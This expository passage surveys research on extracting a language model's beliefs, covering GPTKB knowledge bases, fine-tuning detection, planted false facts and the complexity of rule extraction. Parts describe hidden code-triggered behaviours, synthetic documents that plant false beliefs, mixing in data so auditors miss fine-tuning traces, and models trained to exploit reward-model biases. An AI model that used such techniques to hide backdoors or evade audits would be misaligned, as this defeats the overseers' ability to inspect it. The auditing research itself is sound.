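GPTKB applies the same idea on a much larger scale. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built from GPT-4.1, with the American engineer Vannevar Bush as the first subject, or seed. The program prompts the model to list all the facts it knows about the subject as triples. According to the prompt, a very popular subject may have 50 to 100 facts or more and an obscure one only 5 or 10. The prompt also instructs the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.

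A second prompt has the model sort the objects of these triples into named entities, such as people and places, and everything else, such as dates and measurements. New named entities join a queue, and the program asks the model about each one in turn. For example, the 23 triples for the Merlion statue in Singapore include its height, 8.6 metres, and its designer, Lim Nang Seng, whom the program can ask about later.

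The entities in the seed's triples form one layer, the entities in their triples form the next, and Hu and colleagues stopped after ten layers. Where two relations had names with very similar meanings, the program then replaced the rarer name with the more common one, which reduced the number of relations from 936,000 to 381,000. It merged classes (kinds of thing, such as "film") in the same way, which reduced their number from 220,000 to 32,000. It did not merge entities, so one person with two names could have two entries.

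The finished table has 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. It took 18 days and cost $14,136 in fees to OpenAI.

### Errors, contradictions and biases

To estimate the table's accuracy, Hu and colleagues had a program search the web for evidence on 1,000 random triples. It classified 75.5 per cent as true, 5 per cent as plausible and 19.5 per cent as false. When people checked 100 triples, they found 75 per cent true and 14 per cent false.

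Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, also put the accuracy at 75 per cent. The five auditors, four of whom had helped to build the table, contrast this figure with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2 per cent on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge and reasoning. The gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test on academic subjects, while more than half of GPTKB's entities are too obscure to appear in Wikidata, a large public database of facts. Accuracy stayed much the same in the deeper layers of the table, where the entities are more obscure.

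The auditors examined 50 triples that they could not verify. In 32, the object was wrong, though it was often related to the right answer. For example, one triple listed William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he had represented the 17th. Another nine had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or perhaps invented. The last nine had relations that made little sense, probably because the program had wrongly merged different relations. Listing those nine among GPT-4.1's false beliefs would be a mistake, since the model may never have asserted them.

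The table is also inconsistent. Spouse and sibling relations hold in both directions, but only 16 per cent of the spouse triples and 23 per cent of the sibling triples have a matching triple in the other direction. Ghosh and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing spouses to check whether the program had simply not prompted for them. The model gave the right name in 9 cases, nothing in 13, and a wrong answer in the rest.

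They conclude that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric. The test doesn't quite show this, because it requires the model to recall a name. A model could correctly answer that marriage is symmetric and still fail to recall whom a minor historical figure married. Some of the original triples were probably also false, which would leave no correct name to recall. The result is better evidence that GPT-4.1 doesn't apply symmetry when it lists facts, which resembles the one-directional facts that Berglund and colleagues found.

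Some biases in the table are hard to interpret. The nationality is American in 31.5 per cent of cases and Indian in 3.6 per cent, although about 18 per cent of the world's people live in India. Much of this presumably reflects the text GPT-4.1 learned from, and the prompts were in English.

The table lists 1.16 people as female for each one it lists as male, which the auditors take as a sign that OpenAI deliberately corrected for gender bias. But only about 22 per cent of the people in the table have a stated gender. If the model states gender more often for women, women could outnumber men in these triples even if most people in the table are men. In the later GPTKB 2.0, which used a different model and procedure, about 70,000 people are listed as male and 34,000 as female.

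### Whether a second run gives the same table

In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested the procedure on three narrow topics, which were ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. They ran each topic ten times with a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini.

All 30 runs finished by running out of new entities. The Babylon runs produced about 1,670 entities each. When the researchers repeated them in ten languages, the Italian, German and French runs were still going after 96 hours, mainly because the model kept generating slightly different names for the same things. Three of five other models also failed to finish. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples on Babylon when the researchers stopped it, compared with about 12,000 for GPT-4.1-mini. Llama's entities included Iraq's central bank, which was founded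 in 1947.

The repeated English runs produced tables of similar size but rather different contents. For any two Babylon runs, only about a third of the entities that appeared in either table appeared in both. If the tables are equally long, about half of each is missing from the other. Some of the difference is only wording, since 58 per cent of entities had a match when near-synonyms counted. The triples for a single entity also varied. For example, King Hammurabi had 14 in one run and 40 in another, including all 14 from the first.

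Changing the seed or making the model's choice of words more random made almost no difference to these figures. Changing the model made a moderate difference, and changing the language made a large one. Giordano and Razniewski recommend combining several runs, and in their final tables they kept the triples that appeared in at least three of ten runs. This is sensible for anyone interested in beliefs, because an assertion that recurs is more likely to reflect a lasting attitude than one that appears once.

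Nobody has shown that a run on all topics would ever finish. Giordano and Razniewski estimate from the Babylon runs that a topic is complete about 20 layers after the program reaches it. GPTKB v1.5 stopped at layer 10, so by that estimate we can't assume any of its topics is complete.

### Two entries for two Munichs

GPTKB v1.5 identifies each entity by its name alone. "Munich" is both the capital of Bavaria and a 2005 film, so a request for facts about "Munich" may return a mixture of the two. Merging similar names afterwards can't fix this, because one name needs two entries. GPTKB 2.0 therefore determines what each name refers to while building the table (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*).

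Suppose the table already has an entry for Munich, the city, and the model produces the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich). The program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names and shows a model their descriptions and the new triple. The model can choose one of the five, answer that none fits, or say it is unsure. Here none fits, because a city can't be an actor's notable work. The model then writes a short description of the new entity, which the program uses to check for a match among entities with exactly the same name. It finds none, so the film gets its own entry. When the film reaches the front of the queue, the program includes this description in its request for facts.

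In this way the program reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities, and separated about 132,000 entities that share a name with another. A comparison table that relied on names alone listed 365 members of the Eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, which is still more than the real 21. The program also makes new mistakes. Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases in which it had treated a different name as an alias of an existing entity, and nine were wrong.

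| | First GPTKB run | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

People who checked 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0 found 94.5 per cent true, and an automated check of 1,000 gave 92.8 per cent. Much of the apparent gain over the earlier 75 per cent may come from the automated judge now having a description of each subject, which shows, for example, which Munich a triple is about. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a companion paper by Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, reports that the figure fell to 80 per cent when the judge had no descriptions. The descriptions are still useful, because human readers also have difficulty identifying the subject without them. The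 companion paper also presents a website where readers can look up why the program merged two names or kept them apart.

GPT-5-mini, a second, cheaper model, made those decisions instead of GPT-5.1. If GPT-5-mini wrongly treats two people as one, the table will contain claims about the combined person that neither model would generate.

### What the table is a copy of

In *Epistemic Twins*, Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call what these projects are trying to build an "epistemic twin", a large, human-readable approximation of a language model in symbols. They argue that researchers who test a model on set tasks, or trace its outputs to particular weights, will find only what they thought to look for. With a twin, researchers could collect the model's factual knowledge or beliefs first and decide what to ask afterwards.

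Listing a model's facts can reveal patterns that a benchmark designer probably wouldn't think to test for. In the audit, Ghosh and colleagues plotted the dates in GPTKB v1.5 and found sharp peaks at 1753 and 1758. Most of these dates came from triples about when someone first described a plant or animal, and in those years Carl Linnaeus published the books that founded the modern system of naming them.

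The procedure still restricts what can appear in the table because it asks for triples about named entities. The word "twin" also suggests a closer copy than anyone has made. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) use the more modest term "stated knowledge" for what a model produces in response to an open request. They tested 20 models with the GPTKB prompt, and their results suggest that stated knowledge can include things the model never learned and omit things it did learn.

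One test used 100 made-up entities, such as the International Airport of Andorra and an underground railway in Dresden. Under the prompt's instructions, the right response was an empty list, but GPT-5.4 listed facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. The models could not have learned these facts from any text, so they probably generated them from what they had learned about airports and railways in general. If so, the models did not hold these particular beliefs before the request. An entry about a real but obscure airport could have been generated in the same way, even if it happens to be true.

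The omissions are just as serious. Giordano and Razniewski compared each model's triples with facts from Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents about the same entity. No model stated more than 35 per cent of the reference facts, which is not surprising, since many of them are minor details. But what a model leaves out also depends on its settings. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 entities with its reasoning effort set to low, and for only 15 with it set to high. The weights were the same, so the model knew something about most of the 90. In a smaller experiment on successive GPT models, GPT-5.2 stated far fewer of the reference facts than GPT-5.1, and later versions recovered. It seems more likely that GPT-5.2 listed facts less readily than that it had lost knowledge.

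*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports more direct signs of unstated knowledge. On one set of questions, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights gave the right answer as its first choice 17.2 per cent of the time, but the right answer was among its five likeliest tokens 57.9 per cent of the time. The second figure is probably too high, because a token counted as right if it shared three consecutive letters with the answer. The evidence from the version with 70 billion weights is firmer. When Tao and colleagues prevented it from answering "unsure", its accuracy on questions about popular subjects rose from 11.2 to 23 per cent. Some of the extra right answers may be lucky guesses, and it is debatable whether a model believes an answer it gives only when it can't decline to give one. But a list of the model's beliefs that omits these answers will not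 predict what the model does under different instructions.

### Particular facts and general rules

Even a complete and accurate table of this kind would list only particular claims. "Lim Nang Seng designed the Merlion statue" is a particular claim, like "Ann is out today", whereas the rule about Fridays and bicycles is general. Jo could not use a table with one triple for each of Ann's past visits to work out what the robot will predict next Friday. GPTKB's prompt instructs the model to return an empty list if the subject isn't a named entity, so GPTKB isn't meant to collect general statements about nurses or bicycles.

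We could try to recover the general rules by looking for patterns in the triples. Among the nurses in GPTKB v1.5 whose gender is stated, women outnumber men by 39.5 to 1. A program that searches for rules would therefore find "if someone is a nurse, she is female", which would hold for about 97.5 per cent of those nurses. Blum and colleagues got a similar rule about nurses by querying much older models.

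GPT-4.1 may use such a rule and fill in "female" whenever it lists facts about a nurse, or it may have learned each nurse's gender separately, from texts that mostly discuss women. The triples would be the same either way. To find out which is true, a researcher would have to describe a nurse who wasn't in the training data, leave out anything that indicates gender, and record which gender the model gives. The dates are ambiguous in the same way, since the model may have memorised thousands of species that Linnaeus named in 1753, or it may tend to answer "1753" whenever it is unsure about a plant.

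The spouse triples show how misleading a pattern could be. Suppose a program tests the rule "if A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse" on 100 triples. In 16 cases, as in the audit, the table has the reverse triple. Suppose it lists no spouse for B in another 80 cases and a different spouse in the remaining 4. Since the table is incomplete, the program could reasonably ignore the 80 cases with no entry. The rule would then be right in 16 of 20 cases, or 80 per cent, and would look like something the model had learned. Yet GPT-4.1 supplied only 9 of the 100 missing spouses when the auditors asked for them. The pattern would be in the table because real marriages are symmetric and the training text describes them, whether or not the model ever infers one direction from the other.

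### Adding rules to make the answers agree

Other researchers have used general rules to make a model's stated beliefs consistent. BeliefBank, a system from 2021, stores a model's answers to yes-or-no questions, along with a confidence for each. It also has constraints that its designers supplied. Suppose the stored answers include "a trout is a fish" with a confidence of 0.9 and "a trout is a mammal" with 0.6, and a constraint rules out being both. A program called a constraint solver then looks for the changes that remove the most conflict while overriding as little confidence as possible. Here it would reverse the answer about mammals. BeliefBank can also add stored beliefs to later prompts, for example by putting "a trout is a fish" before a question about whether a trout has gills.

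None of this changes the model's weights, so the improved beliefs belong to the model and BeliefBank together. The constraints are general rules of the kind GPTKB lacks, but they are built-in beliefs of the combined system, because people wrote them. REFLEX, a successor from 2023, comes closer to the model's own rules. It has the model generate statements that would support or undermine each possible answer, checks whether the model accepts those statements and the inferences between them, then uses a solver to resolve the contradictions. But as with Magnini and colleagues' questions, the model may accept an inference without using it.

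One can also reason with the contradictions left in. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues have a language model judge whether it can verify each simple statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. If it can do only one, its position is clear. If it can do neither, it is uncertain, and if it can do both, it contradicts itself. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a model that both verified and refuted "Ann is out" would be committed to every claim about the shop, including false ones. Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about Ann doesn't imply every claim about the shop. This is the better choice for a list of what a model itself believes, because BeliefBank's repairs, like those of Magnini and colleagues, hide contradictions in the model's answers.

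## Identifying what one round of further training added

Hu and colleagues checked GPTKB's triples against the web, which showed how many were true but not how many GPT-4.1 believed. Nobody has a list of what GPT-4.1 learned in training to check a table of its beliefs against. Fine-tuning gets around this by letting an experimenter choose one more thing for a trained model to learn and train it on suitable data. The experimenter can then test whether a method for finding learned beliefs identifies the addition.

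In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general task, which is to answer, in ordinary language, a question about how a model and a fine-tuned version of it differ. They point out that the reverse, making two models that differ in a known way, is much simpler because it takes only a dataset and a training run.

The answer key can still be incomplete, because the experimenter knows what was in the data but not everything the model learned from it. For example, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models trained on risky financial advice. These models had also begun to behave badly on other subjects, so a description had to mention this broader misalignment to get full marks.

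### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model what it has learned. Goel and colleagues credit *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, with finding that language models have some ability to answer questions about their own fine-tuning. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues set a harder test, in which the model has to state something that isn't written in any training document.

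In one task, researchers gave five cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction from a coded city to a known one. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't just name a close neighbour. Afterwards, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average, with none of these statements in the prompt. They also gave 57 per cent probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

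Another task required the model to learn general rules, not particular claims like "City 50337 is Paris". Treutlein and colleagues chose 19 arithmetic functions, such as adding 14, or dividing by 3 and rounding down, and gave each a random six-letter name. The training data included examples such as 19 becoming 6, but no definitions. When asked what a named function computes, GPT-3.5 could write correct code for most of the simple functions, but had more trouble with complicated ones. A model that gave the same one of the 19 definitions every time would have been right about 5 per cent of the time.

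These models could also work backwards from a function's output to its input, although they had been trained only in the other direction. This seems to contradict Berglund and colleagues' finding that models learn facts in only one direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to invert simple functions in pre-training, whereas nothing in pre-training links an invented composer to an invented title.

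A rule table needs entries like a correct definition, which covers every whole number in one line. But GPT-3.5 might still calculate the answers with a set of partial rules, as Llama3-8B does for subtraction.

Names such as City 50337 also helped. In a further task, each training example showed three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, without naming the function or mentioning that there were two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. But when it had to choose the right pair of functions from several options, it did poorly, though better than guessing. Most of what a model learns in pre-training also has no convenient label to ask about, so an auditor has to think of a topic, such as nurses, before asking what the model has learned about it.

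GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Both are now old, so current models may do better still. Scale may not help, though, when training has made a behaviour depend on a condition that the question doesn't meet.

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models to bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, only when a message began with "Your SEP code is" and three specific digits. They then asked each model, without the code, what topic it had been trained on. A second model guessed the topic from the reply, and a judge scored the guess from 1 to 5. The average score was 1.21 for Qwen3-4B and 1.12 for Gemma3-4B, which each have about 4 billion weights. Asking Qwen3-4B 20 varied questions instead raised its score only to 1.38.

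Training can make self-reports more accurate. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This suggests a model can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same records lacks.

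### Comparing activations before and after

Minder and colleagues looked for signs of fine-tuning without prompting the model about it. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model and its fine-tuned version and recorded the activations of a middle layer at the first five tokens. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across texts. For example, two units might go from activations of 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.5 on one text, and from 0.7 and 0.1 to 1.0 and 0.2 on another. The average change is 0.3 for the first unit and 0.05 for the second. The first unit shifts by the same amount on both texts, even though neither text has anything to do with the fine-tuning.

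Researchers can interpret the average change by inserting it into the model while it processes a simple prompt and recording which words become likely. They can also scale the change and add it to the activations while the model answers ordinary questions. One model had been trained only on number sequences chosen to make it prefer cats. Inserting the change made "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" likely. With the scaled change added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about "a cozy cat coffee".

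To measure how useful these clues were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent built on GPT-5. The agent could also send a few prompts to both versions of the model before describing what the fine-tuning was for. Another model graded this description from 1 to 5 against the answer key. The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, with between 1 and 32 billion weights, and compared the results with those of agents that could only chat.

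| Evidence available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation changes and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation changes only | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 prompts, no activation changes | 39% | 1% |

The activation changes clearly helped, but for the 20 of 33 models that had learned false facts from invented documents, a grade of 2 required only naming the subject. For a model trained to accept that cakes should bake at 450°F, "cake baking" was enough, while higher grades required specific claims such as the temperature. In most cases, then, the agent could have named the subject of a rule table but written few of its rules.

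Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. They tested this on three small fine-tuned models by taking the part of the activations that lay along the average change from fine-tuning and replacing it with the same part from the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two. They think the third didn't improve because fine-tuning had changed its activations so much that any such replacement did damage.

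If the traces come from overfitting, more varied training should hide them, and it did. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten documents about the false fact weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. In one of the small models, the false belief weakened along with the traces, but in the other two it mostly survived, so the method missed something those models had still learned.

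### Putting a change in the weights into words

Goel and colleagues combined self-report with training. They made 4,760 copies of a model, each with a different hidden topic and a secret code. Each copy's weights differed slightly from the original's, and every table of changes was one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For example, the column (1, 2) and the row (3, −1) change four weights by 3, −1, 6 and −2. In a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, 2,000 numbers would determine all million changes, but a person still could not interpret them.

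They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works with any of these copies. They added the adapter to a copy, asked "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusted the adapter to make the correct answer more likely. Training reduced an error equal to the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the error falls from 2.3 to 0.1. They used 4,660 copies for training and kept 100 for testing.

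A second adapter learned to recover headlines. Each copy for this task had trained on 100 invented news stories. The stories all expanded on a single headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, without including it. The table shows the average scores for Qwen3-4B, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
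| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter scored close to perfect on the task it had been trained for, without needing the secret code. The topic adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the code. The test topics were new and the question was always the same, so its answers can't have been lucky guesses. The information must have come from the changed weights or their effects on the activations.

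On the other task, each adapter was hardly better than simply asking the model. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets might fix this. For now, the user has to know what kind of thing the model learned before choosing an adapter, and an auditor usually doesn't know that.

They also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic. On each of five models, it got none of the 100 test cases right, which is no better than guessing. A complete rule for one of these copies would be "if the message starts with this code, then bring up basketball". The method could recover the conclusion of such a rule but not the condition. The condition may matter more to an auditor, because it determines who can set off the behaviour.

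Goel and colleagues suspect that conditions are inherently harder to recover. Someone who reads the program for a locked website can learn what happens after a correct password without being able to work out the password. The researchers' codes had only three unknown digits, so a program given the form of the code could try all 1,000 possibilities. Trying every ten-letter sequence would be hopeless.

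### Planting a false fact

Even when a method identifies the right subject and claim, the model might only be repeating the claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold planted false facts. For each of 24 facts, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, and a language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as textbook passages and news articles. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B for each fact on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

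Some of the facts were plausible events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Others were technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant errors contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

Slocum and colleagues first checked whether the models used the facts in related tasks. They might ask the model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, to write oven software or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They then tested whether the models kept their beliefs when challenged. In one test, they told the model in the prompt that it had been trained on something false and should rely on common sense. In another, they had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

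Most planted facts passed both kinds of test, though the most blatantly false ones often failed. They did better than facts that the researchers only put in the prompt, which the models used in related tasks but often abandoned in an argument. They also did better than facts planted with AlphaEdit, a program that edits selected weights, as Meng and colleagues did to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. AlphaEdit often planted one consequence of a fact without the others. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a slight disadvantage, because it works on single sentences and the researchers had to split each story into many of them.

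Longer reasoning had little effect on the planted beliefs. The researchers tested this with six facts in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning, and allowed it up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case the model's reasoning included 350°F as common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

Two of the results make it harder to compile a rule table. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated it. Listing either "gravity follows an inverse cube law" or its denial would be misleading without a note of when the model acts on it. Slocum and colleagues also compared models trained on varied documents with models trained on rewordings of one description. Both did about equally well on direct questions, but the models trained on varied documents were much more likely to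 use the fact elsewhere. Direct questions could therefore produce the same entry for a belief that affects much of what a model does and for one that affects very little.

The researchers also used probes on the models' activations. Ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge, classified most planted facts as true and the facts these had replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 subjects about which they had planted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. These probes picked out most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training and three of the five dated before it.

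Most planted falsehoods, then, can be distinguished from ordinary knowledge, though not necessarily because the model disbelieves them. For example, the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used this difference.

Training can also teach a model to believe whatever is stated in its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning on 200 to 500 documents per fact, each with the fact stated in the prompt. This worked better than prompting an unmodified model, but the resulting beliefs were weaker under repeated challenge than those of models trained without the prompt on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

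### From a recent change to everything learned before

The results on activations are discouraging for using the same methods to list what a model learned in pre-training. Minder and colleagues found that the traces were minimal or absent in models broadly trained to hold conversations. They also compared some of their narrowly trained models with versions from before the conversational training, so that the difference included both stages. The agent still identified the narrow topic about as well as before, because the last, narrow stage dominated the difference. Pre-training is far broader than conversational training, so its individual lessons should be even harder to separate.

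Pre-training also has no useful "before" model. The starting point is a network with random weights, so the difference between it and the trained model includes everything the model has learned. Training an adapter like Goel and colleagues' would require thousands of examples in which somebody already knew what a model had learned from a whole pre-training run. They raise the possibility of applying a larger adapter to the original model, but haven't tested it.

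Planted facts are also unusual in how often training repeats them. Slocum and colleagues found that a false fact typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, all supporting it. Many facts in ordinary training text appear only a few times, among millions of unrelated ones. But Slocum and colleagues also succeeded with an equal mixture of planted documents and web text, which shows that a belief can be deep without the training being completely narrow. Minder and colleagues' agents failed at the same proportion, although the models in the two experiments differed greatly in size.

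The methods are more promising for changes to a finished model. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records, it can compare the result with the original. Minder and colleagues found weaker but still partly detectable traces in models adapted to a whole field. The hospital's model is more like these than like one trained only on text about cakes. But a company could mix in unrelated data to hide what it had added, and failing to detect a trace wouldn't show that the model had learned nothing.

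### What a model is able to report

Self-report doesn't require a copy of the model from before training, so it could in principle cover pre-training too. How much it can reveal depends on which of the model's internal states can affect what it says about itself. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in several Claude models (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

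The researchers first measured how a small change in activations at one layer affects the words the model is likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. If raising an activation by one unit would raise the score for "rugby" by 2 in half of the prompts and not at all in the others, the average effect is 1. Averaging separates an activation's general tendency to make the model mention rugby from its effect in one particular text. The method gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the activations, and the researchers can list the words whose directions are most active at any moment.

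To test whether these directions affect what the model reports, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activations that represent a concept into a part built from a few word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in a typical concept. But swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for an equally large swap of the remainder.

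The model also reasons with the part it can report. When it is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the direction for "spider" becomes active in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

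Other behaviour doesn't depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Someone relying on the model's report would have listed the belief that the passage was French, even though the model continued it as if it were Spanish.

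Line breaking is a similar case, but without a misleading report. The model could continue a text with lines of about 46 characters and break its own lines in roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared among the active words. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers did become active, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. The model could therefore report the line length, but it didn't use the reportable version to break lines. An auditor who didn't ask about line length would have found no sign of it in the list of active words.

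The technique can also reveal concepts that are absent from a model's output. In a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, "reward" and "bias" were active. In another, trained to write malicious code, the active words included "secretly" and "trick". This is useful evidence of what the training added, but the basic technique finds only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary. Like a probe, it also shows only what is active at that moment, not lasting beliefs, such as the belief that spiders have eight legs.

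## Why a complete and correct table is hard to get

A rule table could state the belief that spiders have eight legs in one line. But some simple regularities would take hundreds of thousands of lines, even for a tiny network, and better extraction methods cannot reduce that number unless the rules take a different form. Someone also has to compute the table, put its conditions into words and check that it is correct.

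### Short networks with long tables

Suppose a unit has 21 on/off inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 11, so it is active when at least 11 inputs are on. An ordinary rule of the form "if these inputs are on, then the unit is active" has to name at least 11 inputs, because if it named only 10, the other 11 could all be off and the unit would be inactive. Any 11 inputs are enough, so the table needs one rule for each of the 352,716 ways to choose 11 inputs from 21. A single M-of-N rule, "at least 11 of the 21", covers them all.

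Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler prove in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* that if conditions can only require inputs to be on, exactly one table has no redundancy, and it is also the smallest. For the majority unit, that is the table with 352,716 rules, so no program could find a shorter table of ordinary rules.

M-of-N rules don't always help. Suppose a network's output is active when an odd number of its 20 inputs are on. Changing any one input changes the output, so a rule that left an input out would cover both an odd case and an even one. So each rule has to include all 20 inputs and covers only one combination. Half of the 1,048,576 combinations are odd, so the table needs 524,288 rules.

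A network with 21 units can detect whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are on. Twenty middle units have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and the output unit gives them alternating weights of +1 and −1. If three inputs are on, the output unit receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are on, it receives 0. The phrase "an odd number of inputs are on" describes this network completely, but an extraction program can produce it only if its designers included "odd" among the permitted conditions.

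Tables can also fail to be unique. Suppose a unit is active unless *a*, *b* and *c* are all on or all off. Either of these tables describes it:

| One table | Another table |
|---|---|
| If *a* and not *b*, then active | If *b* and not *a*, then active |
| If *b* and not *c*, then active | If *c* and not *b*, then active |
| If *c* and not *a*, then active | If *a* and not *c*, then active |

Each table needs all three of its rules, and the two tables have no rule in common. Lehmann and colleagues prove that this can happen once conditions may require an input to be off. All six rules are true of the unit, so it would be odd to say that it believes only the three that a program happened to print. A list of beliefs should probably contain all six, even though three are enough for prediction.

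If a network's output is a number rather than a yes or no, even a very long table may not describe the network completely. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies networks of ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose such a network takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns it unchanged. One rule might be "if the input is between 0.5 and 0.6, then the output is between 0.5 and 0.6". Another network could output 0.52 where this one outputs 0.55 and still obey the rule. Narrower ranges would reduce the possible difference but not eliminate it.

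Wurm proves that a finite, consistent set of such rules can fix a ReLU network's output for every input only if that output is the same for every input. For any other network, Wurm takes a small region where the output varies and where each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere, then slightly changes which inputs in that region produce which outputs. The altered network breaks no rule because the original network already gave each of these outputs under the same conditions.

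Wurm's theorem is limited in two ways. It covers only rules that put one condition on the input and a separate one on the output, so it doesn't cover "the output equals the input", which compares the two and describes the example perfectly. The proof also relies on outputs that vary continuously, so it doesn't apply to a table that only has to predict whether Ann is in or out. Some comparative rules don't help, though. "If one patient is older than another, the predicted risk is no lower" is true of any network that predicts the same risk for everybody, and Wurm shows that no set made up only of rules like this can determine what a network does.

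### What the complexity results rule out

Even when a short table exists, finding it can take too long. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of famous problems, including many in logic and scheduling. A method is fast if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any of these problems, and most experts think none exists.

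*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004), a short critique of the field, cites a 1996 result by Golea showing that in many cases it is NP-hard to extract rules, either from a trained network or directly from the data. Somebody who skipped the network and looked for rules in the data could therefore face the same difficulty.

Shortening a table is also hard. Suppose a program has already run the network on every possible input and only needs to summarise the answers in as few if-then rules as possible. In *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues give a simplified proof that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check. Masek first proved this in 1979. Feldman proved that even getting within a certain factor of the shortest length is NP-hard, and that this factor grows with the number of inputs.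 For *d* inputs, the best fast method he describes only guarantees a table at most about *d* times the shortest length, up to a constant factor. With 20 inputs, a table that could have had 50 rules might have around 1,000.

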